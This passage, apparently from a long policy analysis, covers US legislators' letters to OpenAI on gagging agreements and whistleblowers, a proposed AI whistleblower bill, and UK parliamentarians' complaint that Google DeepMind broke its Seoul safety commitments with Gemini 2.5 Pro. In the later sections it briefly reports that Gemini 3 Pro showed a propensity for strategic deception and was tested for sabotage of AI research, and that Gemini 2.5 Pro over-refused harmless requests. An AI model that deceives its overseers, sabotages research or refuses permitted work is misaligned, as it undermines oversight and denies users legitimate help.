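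None of the three letters could compel an answer. Grassley signed as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee and gave a committee aide as his contact, but he had no subpoena power. Warren and Trahan signed simply as members of Congress. Their leverage, like Grassley's, was publicity. Grassley's letter went exclusively to The Washington Post, while Warren and Trahan gave theirs to The Verge, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

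### What OpenAI answered, and what it left open

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded to Grassley's letter by saying that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May" and had since updated its documents, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald. She added that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Altman posted on X the same day that OpenAI had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which he said it had never done.

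If these statements are accurate, OpenAI had dropped the worst terms before any of the legislators wrote. Press coverage and angry former employees deserve most of the credit. The letters may have helped bring about later changes. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had sent staff another notice and updated the relevant documents in July, but the SEC complaint also became public that month, so it is hard to say what prompted those changes.

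Bourgeois did not mention that Kwon's promise to the senators excluded mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Companies often use such agreements to settle disputes with departing staff, and they are not generally sinister, but they still silence the employee. Outsiders would need to know how many former staff had mutual agreements to judge how much the exception mattered, and neither Bourgeois nor Altman gave a number.

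The threat of losing vested equity could have discouraged employees from speaking out even if, as Altman said, OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's. An employee who signed and stayed quiet would have kept their equity, so their case would not count as one in which the company used the clause.

The biggest gap concerned tender offers. The five senators had asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by excluding them from these share sales, or to explain why it would not and what would prevent abuse. The same critic found Kwon's reply unclear on this point, which puzzled him. He reasoned that even a ruthless company would not want the bad publicity of excluding its critics, especially after Altman had said that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". In his view, OpenAI therefore had every reason to say plainly that it would not exclude anyone, and leaving the question open kept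 former employees a little more afraid than necessary.

That seems right, and neither Altman's post nor Bourgeois's statement filled the gap. A promise not to cancel equity only protects ownership, so OpenAI could keep the hypothetical researcher with $2 million out of a sale without breaking it. Grassley, Warren and Trahan did not repeat the question, so these letters put no further pressure on OpenAI to answer it.

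OpenAI's public statements answered even less of what Grassley had asked. Bourgeois answered the yes-or-no part of his first question, but he had also asked for the new agreements. She gave no figures for requests to disclose or for SEC investigations. The SEC doesn't usually confirm its investigations, so OpenAI's answer would have been one of the few ways for the public to learn whether the whistleblowers' complaint had led to one.

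Grassley's spokesperson, Clare Slattery, told the Post on 1 August that OpenAI had not yet provided the employment documents his staff had requested. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI did so later. Grassley's office mentioned the letter in two press releases in 2025 but did not mention a reply or any documents. That is weak evidence that he got nothing useful, because a company may provide documents on the understanding that a senator will keep them private. Grassley became chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025, which put him in a much stronger position to ask again, but there is no public sign that he used the chairmanship to demand these records.

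It is also unclear whether Warren and Trahan received a reply. Most of their questions were based on what OpenAI had already told the five senators, so those earlier statements don't answer them.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. His cosponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Schatz had led the July 2024 letter. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored a companion bill in the House.

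According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would forbid AI companies to retaliate against current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a failure or lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal or hack AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct fell into one of these categories.

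The bill's provision on failing to respond to a danger partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter. If an engineer told her managers that a model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, and they launched it anyway, they might not have broken any existing law. Under the bill, she could probably still report them and claim protection.

The bill would protect workers who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* also mentions regulators. Neither mentions warnings to the press or the public. The non-disparagement dispute was largely about public criticism, and Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI openly. If those summaries are complete, the bill would do little for someone in his position.

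Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double the back pay owed and compensation for damages. They would have six years to bring a claim, compared with three under the main law protecting federal employees, according to Legal 500. Reinstatement and back pay suit someone who was fired, but a former employee whom OpenAI kept out of a tender offer has no job to recover and no lost wages, and would presumably have to seek damages instead. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no rewards.

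It could also be hard to prove that a company retaliated. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to expand the current proposals, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A law against retaliation would let someone in her position bring a claim if the bill covered her kind of complaint, but she would still need evidence of the company's motive.

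The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on the bill. According to his office, 22 groups wrote to HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy, later that year to support it. In June 2026, Legisletter still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators from both parties objected to a range of bills in the last week before the election recess. It is unclear who blocked Grassley's bill, or whether he withdrew the request, but Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

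There is no sign that the bill passed in the remaining weeks of 2026. If it didn't, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Republicans will no longer chair the committee that has to consider it. That may not hurt the bill much, because half of its original Senate sponsors were Democrats.

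### Did the letter lead to the bill?

Grassley's office has linked the bill to his letter to Altman. Its press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, ends with a background note about the letter, and the release about the 22 groups repeats the note. The letter and the bill are both about restrictive agreements that might stop employees from talking to the government. Schatz's support for the bill is another connection, since he had asked OpenAI about the same problem.

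None of this proves that Grassley wrote the bill because of the letter or anything OpenAI told him. He said in the letter that he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade. In *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* (2025), from his Senate office, he said most of the whistleblowers he dealt with worked in government. He might well have proposed a bill for AI workers after reading the news, even if he had never written to Altman.

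Whistleblower Network News says that the National Whistleblower Center and others had also called on Congress over the previous year to pass an AI whistleblower law, arguing that workers in nuclear and airline safety already had such protections. When Grassley introduced the bill, the center's chairman, Stephen Kohn, said it "answers the call" for protection. Kohn was the lawyer behind the SEC complaint that had prompted Grassley's letter.

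The letter and the bill most likely had the same origin. OpenAI employees went to the press and the SEC, their lawyer campaigned for a change in the law, and Grassley, who already cared about the issue, took it up first in a letter and then in a bill. The letter probably helped establish him as the senator to approach about AI whistleblowers. The 2025 releases quote no revealing answers from OpenAI, which suggests that he received none, since he would have had good reason to quote them in support of the bill.

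## March to August 2025: UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its promises

In August 2025, British parliamentarians wrote to Google DeepMind, accusing it of breaking the Seoul commitments. They complained that Google had published documents late or not at all after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable AI model at the time, on 25 March 2025. Their complaint didn't rely on a leak, whereas the US legislators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 were mostly reacting to leaks and complaints from its staff.

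### What Google had promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists one of them as "Google / Google DeepMind". In it, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said the commitments would "help establish important best practices". Some later press reports wrongly date the summit to February 2024.

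The dispute over Gemini was about three of the eight numbered paragraphs in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The wording below is from the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Limits on the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, "including before deploying that model or system" | They "should also consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
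| VII | To "provide public transparency" on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI | Not if it would "increase risk", or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" |
| VIII | To explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks | None stated |

The promise of public transparency was weak from the start, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* pointed out in 2024. Companies that withheld information from the public were still supposed to share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. The commitments define a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google has its headquarters in the United States, but Google DeepMind has its in London, and the UK government had listed both names.

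The companies defined "frontier AI" in the text but not "deploying", and they didn't say how soon after a release they would publish anything. Much of the later argument was about these two omissions.

### A release without a model card

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced the new model as "experimental" in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). He said it was available to developers in Google AI Studio and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. He gave its scores on maths, science and coding tests and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but he did not mention safety tests.

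Four days later, on 29 March, Google opened the model to all Gemini app users. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", according to Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*. Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available* reported that people who didn't pay had tighter usage limits.

Google had still not published a model card setting out the model's tests and risks. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the model's production launch.

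*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew wider attention to the missing report on 9 April. A week earlier, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The tests the spokesperson listed were internal. Nolan and Kahn also asked whether Google had submitted the model to UK AISI or its US counterpart. The spokesperson's statement didn't address that, although Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

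### The short card and the longer one

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. About two of its seven numbered pages cover safety. Google wrote that the new model broke the company's content rules slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro did in automated tests. It said the new model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

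The card had little on the main risks covered by the Seoul commitments, such as help with weapons or hacking. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for detecting dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. It promised a separate report on those "soon", and a technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. It mentioned no outside testers.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted his suspicion that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release. His more innocent explanation was that Google had finished testing but now withheld its results until a model reached all users. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that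 the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the short card with a 17-page version that did include results on dangerous capabilities. A 9 May revision, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), presents those results. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to warn the company when a model is approaching those levels.

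Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level but had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it was responding by testing models more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The longer card also mentioned "third party external testers" for the first time, without naming them. Google wrote that it did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks itself, and that its outside testers covered chemistry. But it reported only its own results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so the card did not include what the outside testers had found about chemical weapons.

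Fortune reported that Google seemed to have published the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June, though one copy is dated 7 July. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the later letter, none of the reports that Google published between April and June named the outside testers or said whether governments were involved.

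### A protest and a minister's answer

Before the letter, PauseAI, the group behind it, called a protest over the same complaint for 30 June outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the event as the group's biggest yet.

On 2 July a parliamentarian asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in a written question how the government assessed Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark (2025), a minister in the department at the time, replied on 7 July under the heading *Google: Artificial Intelligence*. She wrote that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was talking to all the major developers, including Google DeepMind, about their safety frameworks. She also welcomed Google's "recently published" framework on the risk of deceptive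 AI and the company's plans to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

This didn't answer the question, because Clark did not say whether Google had complied or whether the government had looked into it. The framework she praised was probably the version that Google DeepMind dates to 4 February 2025, seven weeks before the company released the model. Publishing the framework in February does not show that the company followed it in March.

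The question was also a little too broad. Nobody had asked Clark directly whether and when UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, and she didn't volunteer that information.

Her caution fitted the government's wider position. Her boss, Peter Kyle, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, TIME noted, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. A minister who found that Google had broken a voluntary promise would have been asked why the government had not yet made it mandatory.

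### The letter of 29 August

PauseAI UK gave the letter to TIME before publishing it on 29 August 2025. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that no safety report had accompanied the release, that the card that followed was "minimal", and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether bodies such as UK AISI had tested the model.

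They then asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent organisations are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

A year earlier, US senators had mostly asked OpenAI what it had done or was doing. The British signatories instead wanted Google to adopt new rules for future releases, and apart from the third demand, they asked for almost no facts about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set no deadline, writing only that they awaited a response.

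TIME and Fortune both reported 60 signatories on the day. The page that PauseAI UK keeps for the letter now lists 63, so three people seem to have signed late or to have been missing from the first count. Headlines about "60 U.K. lawmakers" could also give the impression that all of them sat in the UK Parliament. The 63 break down as follows:

| Where they sit | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| House of Commons | 14 MPs |
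| House of Lords | 20 peers and 2 bishops |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Welsh Senedd | 7 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |

Of the signatories, 36 sat at Westminster and 27 in the devolved legislatures. The 14 MPs made up about 2 percent of the 650-member House of Commons. Only the Westminster group could follow up with written questions to UK ministers, as someone had in July.

The list included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. Kidron said people needed to know the timeline of the testing and who had carried it out.

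### What Google said

Google DeepMind responded through the press. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". The company gave Fortune much the same statement, along with a general defence of its testing and reporting (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

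Google also gave TIME the information it had withheld in April. The company said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March.

Without that date, the spokesperson's statement is misleading. Someone told that UK AISI checks Google's models "as part of our development process" would probably assume that the institute had tested this one before its release. The statement could be literally true even if the testing came after release, since developers keep working on models that are already in use.

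The letter probably helped prompt this disclosure. Google did not answer the same question in April, but did in August, when TIME was about to report that dozens of parliamentarians were accusing the company of secrecy. Google did not say when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model, at least in TIME's account.

Google does not seem to have published a point-by-point defence, so readers have to infer how it interprets the commitments from what its staff told reporters and from the text of the commitments.

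### Was the "experimental" release a deployment?

Doshi told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before the production launch. That can be sensible. If a company gave an unfinished model to 200 selected testers, few people would say the company had deployed it, and the testers might catch problems before the public ran into them.

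Within four days, Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all free users of its app, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME, and had said publicly that it wanted to reach more people quickly. The signatories argued that a model has been deployed "in every meaningful sense" when anyone on the internet can use it. One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

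The experimental label is also hard to reconcile with Google's documents. In April, Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro into a "public preview" with paid access and higher usage limits for developers, while keeping the experimental version free. The first model card was for the preview, but its benchmark scores came from the experimental model of 25 March. In the May revision, Google said that the model it had previously called "Preview" was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". So the card that Google said had to wait for a later launch described a model that people had already been using for three weeks.

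PauseAI has the better argument here. But paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google says it did that before 25 March. If that is true, Google kept that part of the promise even by PauseAI's definition of deployment.

### Had Google assessed the risks in time?

Bankston suspected that it hadn't, and the two cards give him some support. In the April card, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among the evaluations it had run "prior to release". By the May revision, Google had removed those words and moved the framework tests to their own section, where it wrote that its evaluations of an older model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely" to reach a critical level.

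The reasoning depends on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a critical level of 100 and that Google sets its alert threshold at 70. If Gemini 2.0 scored 50, Google would assume that no model it built before the next round of tests could reach 100, so it could release Gemini 2.5 without waiting for new results. If Gemini 2.5 then scored 75, it would set off the alert but still be below the critical level, which is roughly what happened with cyberattacks.

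Google may have finished the new tests before 25 March and written them up later. Or it may have released the model on the strength of the Gemini 2.0 results and learned of the cyber alert when hundreds of millions of people already had access. Google has apparently not published the dates that would show which happened. The letter would not have obtained them either, because its third demand was for the dates of outside tests, not Google's own.

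Even the second possibility might not count as a breach. The companies promised to "assess the risks", not to run every test on every model. Inferring a new model's risks from an earlier model is a kind of assessment, though a weaker one, especially when the developer was advertising the new model as a big improvement.

### Does a late card keep a promise that names no date?

One critic of the letter argued that Google had not necessarily broken a promise by publishing late. In the Seoul text, companies say they will report a model's capabilities and provide transparency, but they do not say they will do so on release day. Google had published substantial results by 28 April and a full technical report by early July.

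Others replied that people naturally understand such a promise to mean "in time to be useful". A restaurant that promised to tell its customers which dishes contain nuts would not keep that promise by telling them a month after the meal. If Google had wanted a grace period, it could have said in Seoul that it would publish within two months of a release.

The second reading seems closer to what governments and the public would have understood in 2024. But the text sets no deadline, so it is hard to call a delay of 22 or 34 days an outright violation. PauseAI seems to accept this, as its background paper says that the late report and the missing reference to outside testing violated only the "spirit" of paragraph I.

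The signatories were also somewhat unfair about the dates. They wrote that "a month later, only a minimal 'model card' appeared", but that card came out after about three weeks. By the one-month mark, Google had nearly finished or just published the longer version, which they did not mention.

Their second demand was fairly modest, because it would have let Google choose its own timeline. Some people who care about AI safety would prefer a deadline of about a month after release, because they worry that a same-day deadline would make safety staff rush their tests. Google could have met the demand by adopting a deadline like that.

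Google's earlier White House commitments fit this complaint better. In them, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered, and that the reports were supposed to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This promise also set no deadline, but it applied to public releases, so calling the model "experimental" would have done little to excuse Google. The signatories cited only the Seoul commitments, perhaps because British parliamentarians have a better claim to enforce a promise made at a summit their own government co-hosted.

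### Did outsiders have to test the model before release?

A supporter of the letter thought the most serious news was that UK AISI had received access to the model late. If companies give the institute their models only after release, it loses much of its purpose because it cannot warn anyone before the public is exposed. It can still find problems for companies to fix, but it cannot influence the decision to launch.

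That is a good reason to want earlier access, but a weaker reason to say that Google broke its word, because the relevant sentence is loosely worded. Companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", with no time set for them, and independent evaluators and home governments are only examples of who might do them. Under the text's definition, Google's home government is the American one, so Google could argue that it owed UK AISI nothing in particular. That argument is harder to make for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and is named on the UK government's list.

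It is also unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model before release. The supporter thought it very likely that nobody had, because UK AISI hadn't. The spokesperson's statement in early April also suggests this, since it mentioned only internal tests. But a company might well give a small contractor access before a government body, and Google has not said when the other three organisations began testing.

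As with publication, the White House commitments were firmer than the Seoul ones, since they included testing by outside experts before release. If Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis also had to wait until after 25 March, Google would find it harder to defend its conduct under the White House commitments than under the Seoul ones.

### Did Google explain who had tested it?

The case against Google is strongest on paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Companies did not have to involve anyone, so Google could have complied in April with a single sentence, for example by saying that UK AISI had received the model after release and that three named organisations were also testing it. PauseAI calls Google's failure to provide such an explanation an explicit violation.

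Google could argue that paragraph VIII asks for a general account of how a company works with outsiders, not a list for every model. The wording allows this reading, because it refers to "models and systems" in the plural and never mentions individual releases. The signatories may have seen this weakness, since they asked Google to provide the information "for each model release", which would be an odd request if it had already clearly agreed to do so. Google could also argue that companies sometimes need to keep their testers confidential, but the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets in paragraph VII apply only to paragraphs I to VI. Google then named its testers to TIME in August without apparent difficulty, which suggests that secrecy had not been essential.

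The first defence seems weak because Nolan and Kahn asked a direct question about a specific model, which Google did not answer for almost five months. It might have worked if Google had published a general description and nobody had asked for more. But a general promise to explain the role of governments means little if the company won't say whether a government has tested its most important product. Google probably did break paragraph VIII between April and August, though it partly made up for this when it later answered a magazine.

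### Did other developers do worse?

The critic who defended Google's timing also argued that Google was the wrong target. He considered it at worst the third-best company at publishing safety evaluations, far ahead of Meta and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, both of which had signed the Seoul commitments. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one.

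OpenAI published its safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first model card. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so OpenAI had some basis in the text for its decision. Google could hardly have made the same argument about a model that it said beat its rivals.

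Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had picked Google because it was close by. British parliamentarians do have more influence over a company based in London than over xAI. Supporters added that Google DeepMind had a fairly good reputation for safety, so fewer people knew about its lapses.

The comparison matters for deciding whom to criticise first, but it does not excuse Google under paragraph VIII. It may even support Miller's broader case. He told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". A promise that several signatories have stretched or ignored is better evidence for that view than one company's late model card.

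## September 2025 to December 2026: whether Google and the UK government acted on the letter

No reply from Google DeepMind to the 63 parliamentarians has surfaced. In June 2026, PauseAI UK's page for the letter still had the closing line about awaiting a response and showed no reply. The group would have had good reason to publish one, either to claim a win or to complain about a refusal. However, Google may have replied privately to some of the signatories.

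Google made its known comments to journalists instead. In August 2025 it gave TIME the names of some outside testers, which was part of what the signatories wanted. It does not seem to have told reporters how it defines "deployment" or when it would publish future safety reports. The best evidence of whether Google changed its practices is how it released its next models.

### Three later releases

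Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "public preview" on 19 February 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers. The exact model card dates below come from the *Model cards* list on Google DeepMind's website.

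| Model | First release | Card and safety report | Outside testers | Did testing come before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card dated 18 November; safety report the same month | Unnamed in both; Google named three on 11 December | Google's own tests did. Outside tests almost certainly did, but Google gave no dates |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, as a public preview | Card dated 19 February; no separate safety report listed by July | None mentioned | Google's own tests did. Nothing on outside tests |
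| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to vetted experts | Card dated 13 October; safety report the same month | Report has sections on outside tests; names not established | Google said it was giving the US government early access; dates of other outside tests not established |

### Faster reports, but no timetable

Google published safety results much sooner for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose users had waited 34 days for results on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) included these results for the new model. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges but none of 13 newer ones that simulate whole attacks. A comment in the AI newsletter thezvi credited Google for publishing the card and safety results with the release rather than a month later.

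Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a model card on the day of its release. Google ran a full set of its own tests and found the model better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, though still below the critical level. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report for more detail. That report came out three months earlier, so it can't contain results for the newer model.

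The same card shows that Google still relies on a "safety buffer", using an older model's results to judge a newer one, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Publishing a report promptly is less useful if its conclusions can come from an older model, although Google did run new tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Argon, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had more to explain than before because it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching the company's critical levels for cyberattacks and dangerous biological information. Thezvi welcomed the longer report but complained that it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without a way to interpret them.

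If Google first published Argon's model card on 13 October, the card came 13 days after the first outsiders got the model, a longer delay than for the two previous models. The delay matters less than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had not yet opened Argon to everyone when it announced the model.

Google has therefore moved closer to what the signatories wanted, but none of these cards gives a timetable. Google had given a rough one before the letter, when it promised in the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family became generally available. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro contain no such promise, so Google can publish promptly for one model and late for the next without breaking any schedule it has set.

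The list of cards also makes it hard to spot when a card was published late, because it gives only one date for each model, and that can be the date of an update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after Google published the model's first card. Google could easily fix this by listing each model's release date and the date of its first card.

### Who tested the models?

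Google disclosed much more about outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it left out what outsiders had found about chemical weapons. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it summarised outside findings on all its main risk areas:

- On chemical and biological risks, the model could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made things worse.
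- On radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.
- On extremism and harms to democracy, testers ran about 75,000 prompts and found few overtly harmful answers.
- On sabotage of AI research, the model was more capable than earlier Geminis but did not consistently succeed at complex tasks.

Google deserves some credit for publishing the least flattering result, which was that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's staff agreed that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection.

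But it called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers couldn't tell how many there were or who they were. It did name Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, but that trial involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro. The comment in thezvi called the anonymity disappointing and argued that known testers could confirm the basic facts in Google's account. This seems right, because an outside test is more convincing when the tester can publicly object to the developer's summary.

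*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* was posted on Google DeepMind's website on 11 December, 23 days after the date on the card. In it, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode had tested the company's models, "including Gemini 3". Google had given TIME the same three names for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post partly meets the signatories' demand, but it does not link the testers to the findings or give any dates.

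The outside tests very probably came before the release, because Google wrote that the findings informed its judgement that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a critical level, and it relied on that judgement in deciding that the model was fit to release. If so, Google handled this better than it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it gave to UK AISI only after release.

The outside testers examined "a similar earlier version" of the model rather than the released one. Some changes before release are normal because developers need to fix the problems testers find, but further training can also introduce new ones. Google says its own tests found no material change in capability between the two versions, and readers have to trust the company on that point.

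It is also unclear when UK AISI got access to Gemini 3 Pro. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". This does not establish that the institute tested Gemini 3 Pro before its public release, because Google could have written the same sentence about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The signatories had asked for exact timelines to remove this sort of ambiguity.

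Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card no longer mentioned outside testers. It described safety tests by "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team", but those teams could consist entirely of Google employees. Although the newer model was better at hacking, the only outside results Google pointed readers to were for an early version of its predecessor.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing, as well as separate ones on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. If the report gives names and dates, they should be in those sections. A longer account of outside tests would not by itself satisfy the signatories, since Google also described such tests at length for Gemini 3 Pro without identifying the testers.

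Google did, however, say when it announced Argon that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. In April 2025 it had said nothing about government testers, so this is progress, although the 63 parliamentarians presumably cared more about the British government.

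### What counts as deployment

Google does not seem to have publicly accepted the signatories' definition, under which a model is deployed once the public can use it. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that it runs its early-warning tests for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", but did not say there whether an experimental release or a preview would count.

Google treated the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as important enough to need a model card, unlike the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, still called the model a preview in August 2026. If Google had waited for a full production launch, people would have used the model for about six months without a card.

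Google's list of model cards still reflects its old approach in omitting Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, the company released "as an experimental model only". A future model could presumably go without a card for the same reason.

Argon is a harder case. Vetted cybersecurity experts are not the public, so by the signatories' standard Google had not deployed the model on 30 September. That seems sensible for a small group, because a company can learn about a model's dangers from a cautious first release. But a company that gave a model to 100 vetted firms with 500 users each (invented numbers) could also claim that it had not yet deployed the model, despite its 50,000 users. A useful definition of deployment would have to cover restricted releases too, which the signatories' wording does not.

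### Did the letter cause the changes?

Google published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, 24 days after the letter, and the Gemini 3 Pro report followed in November. This improvement in reporting could easily have happened without the letter.

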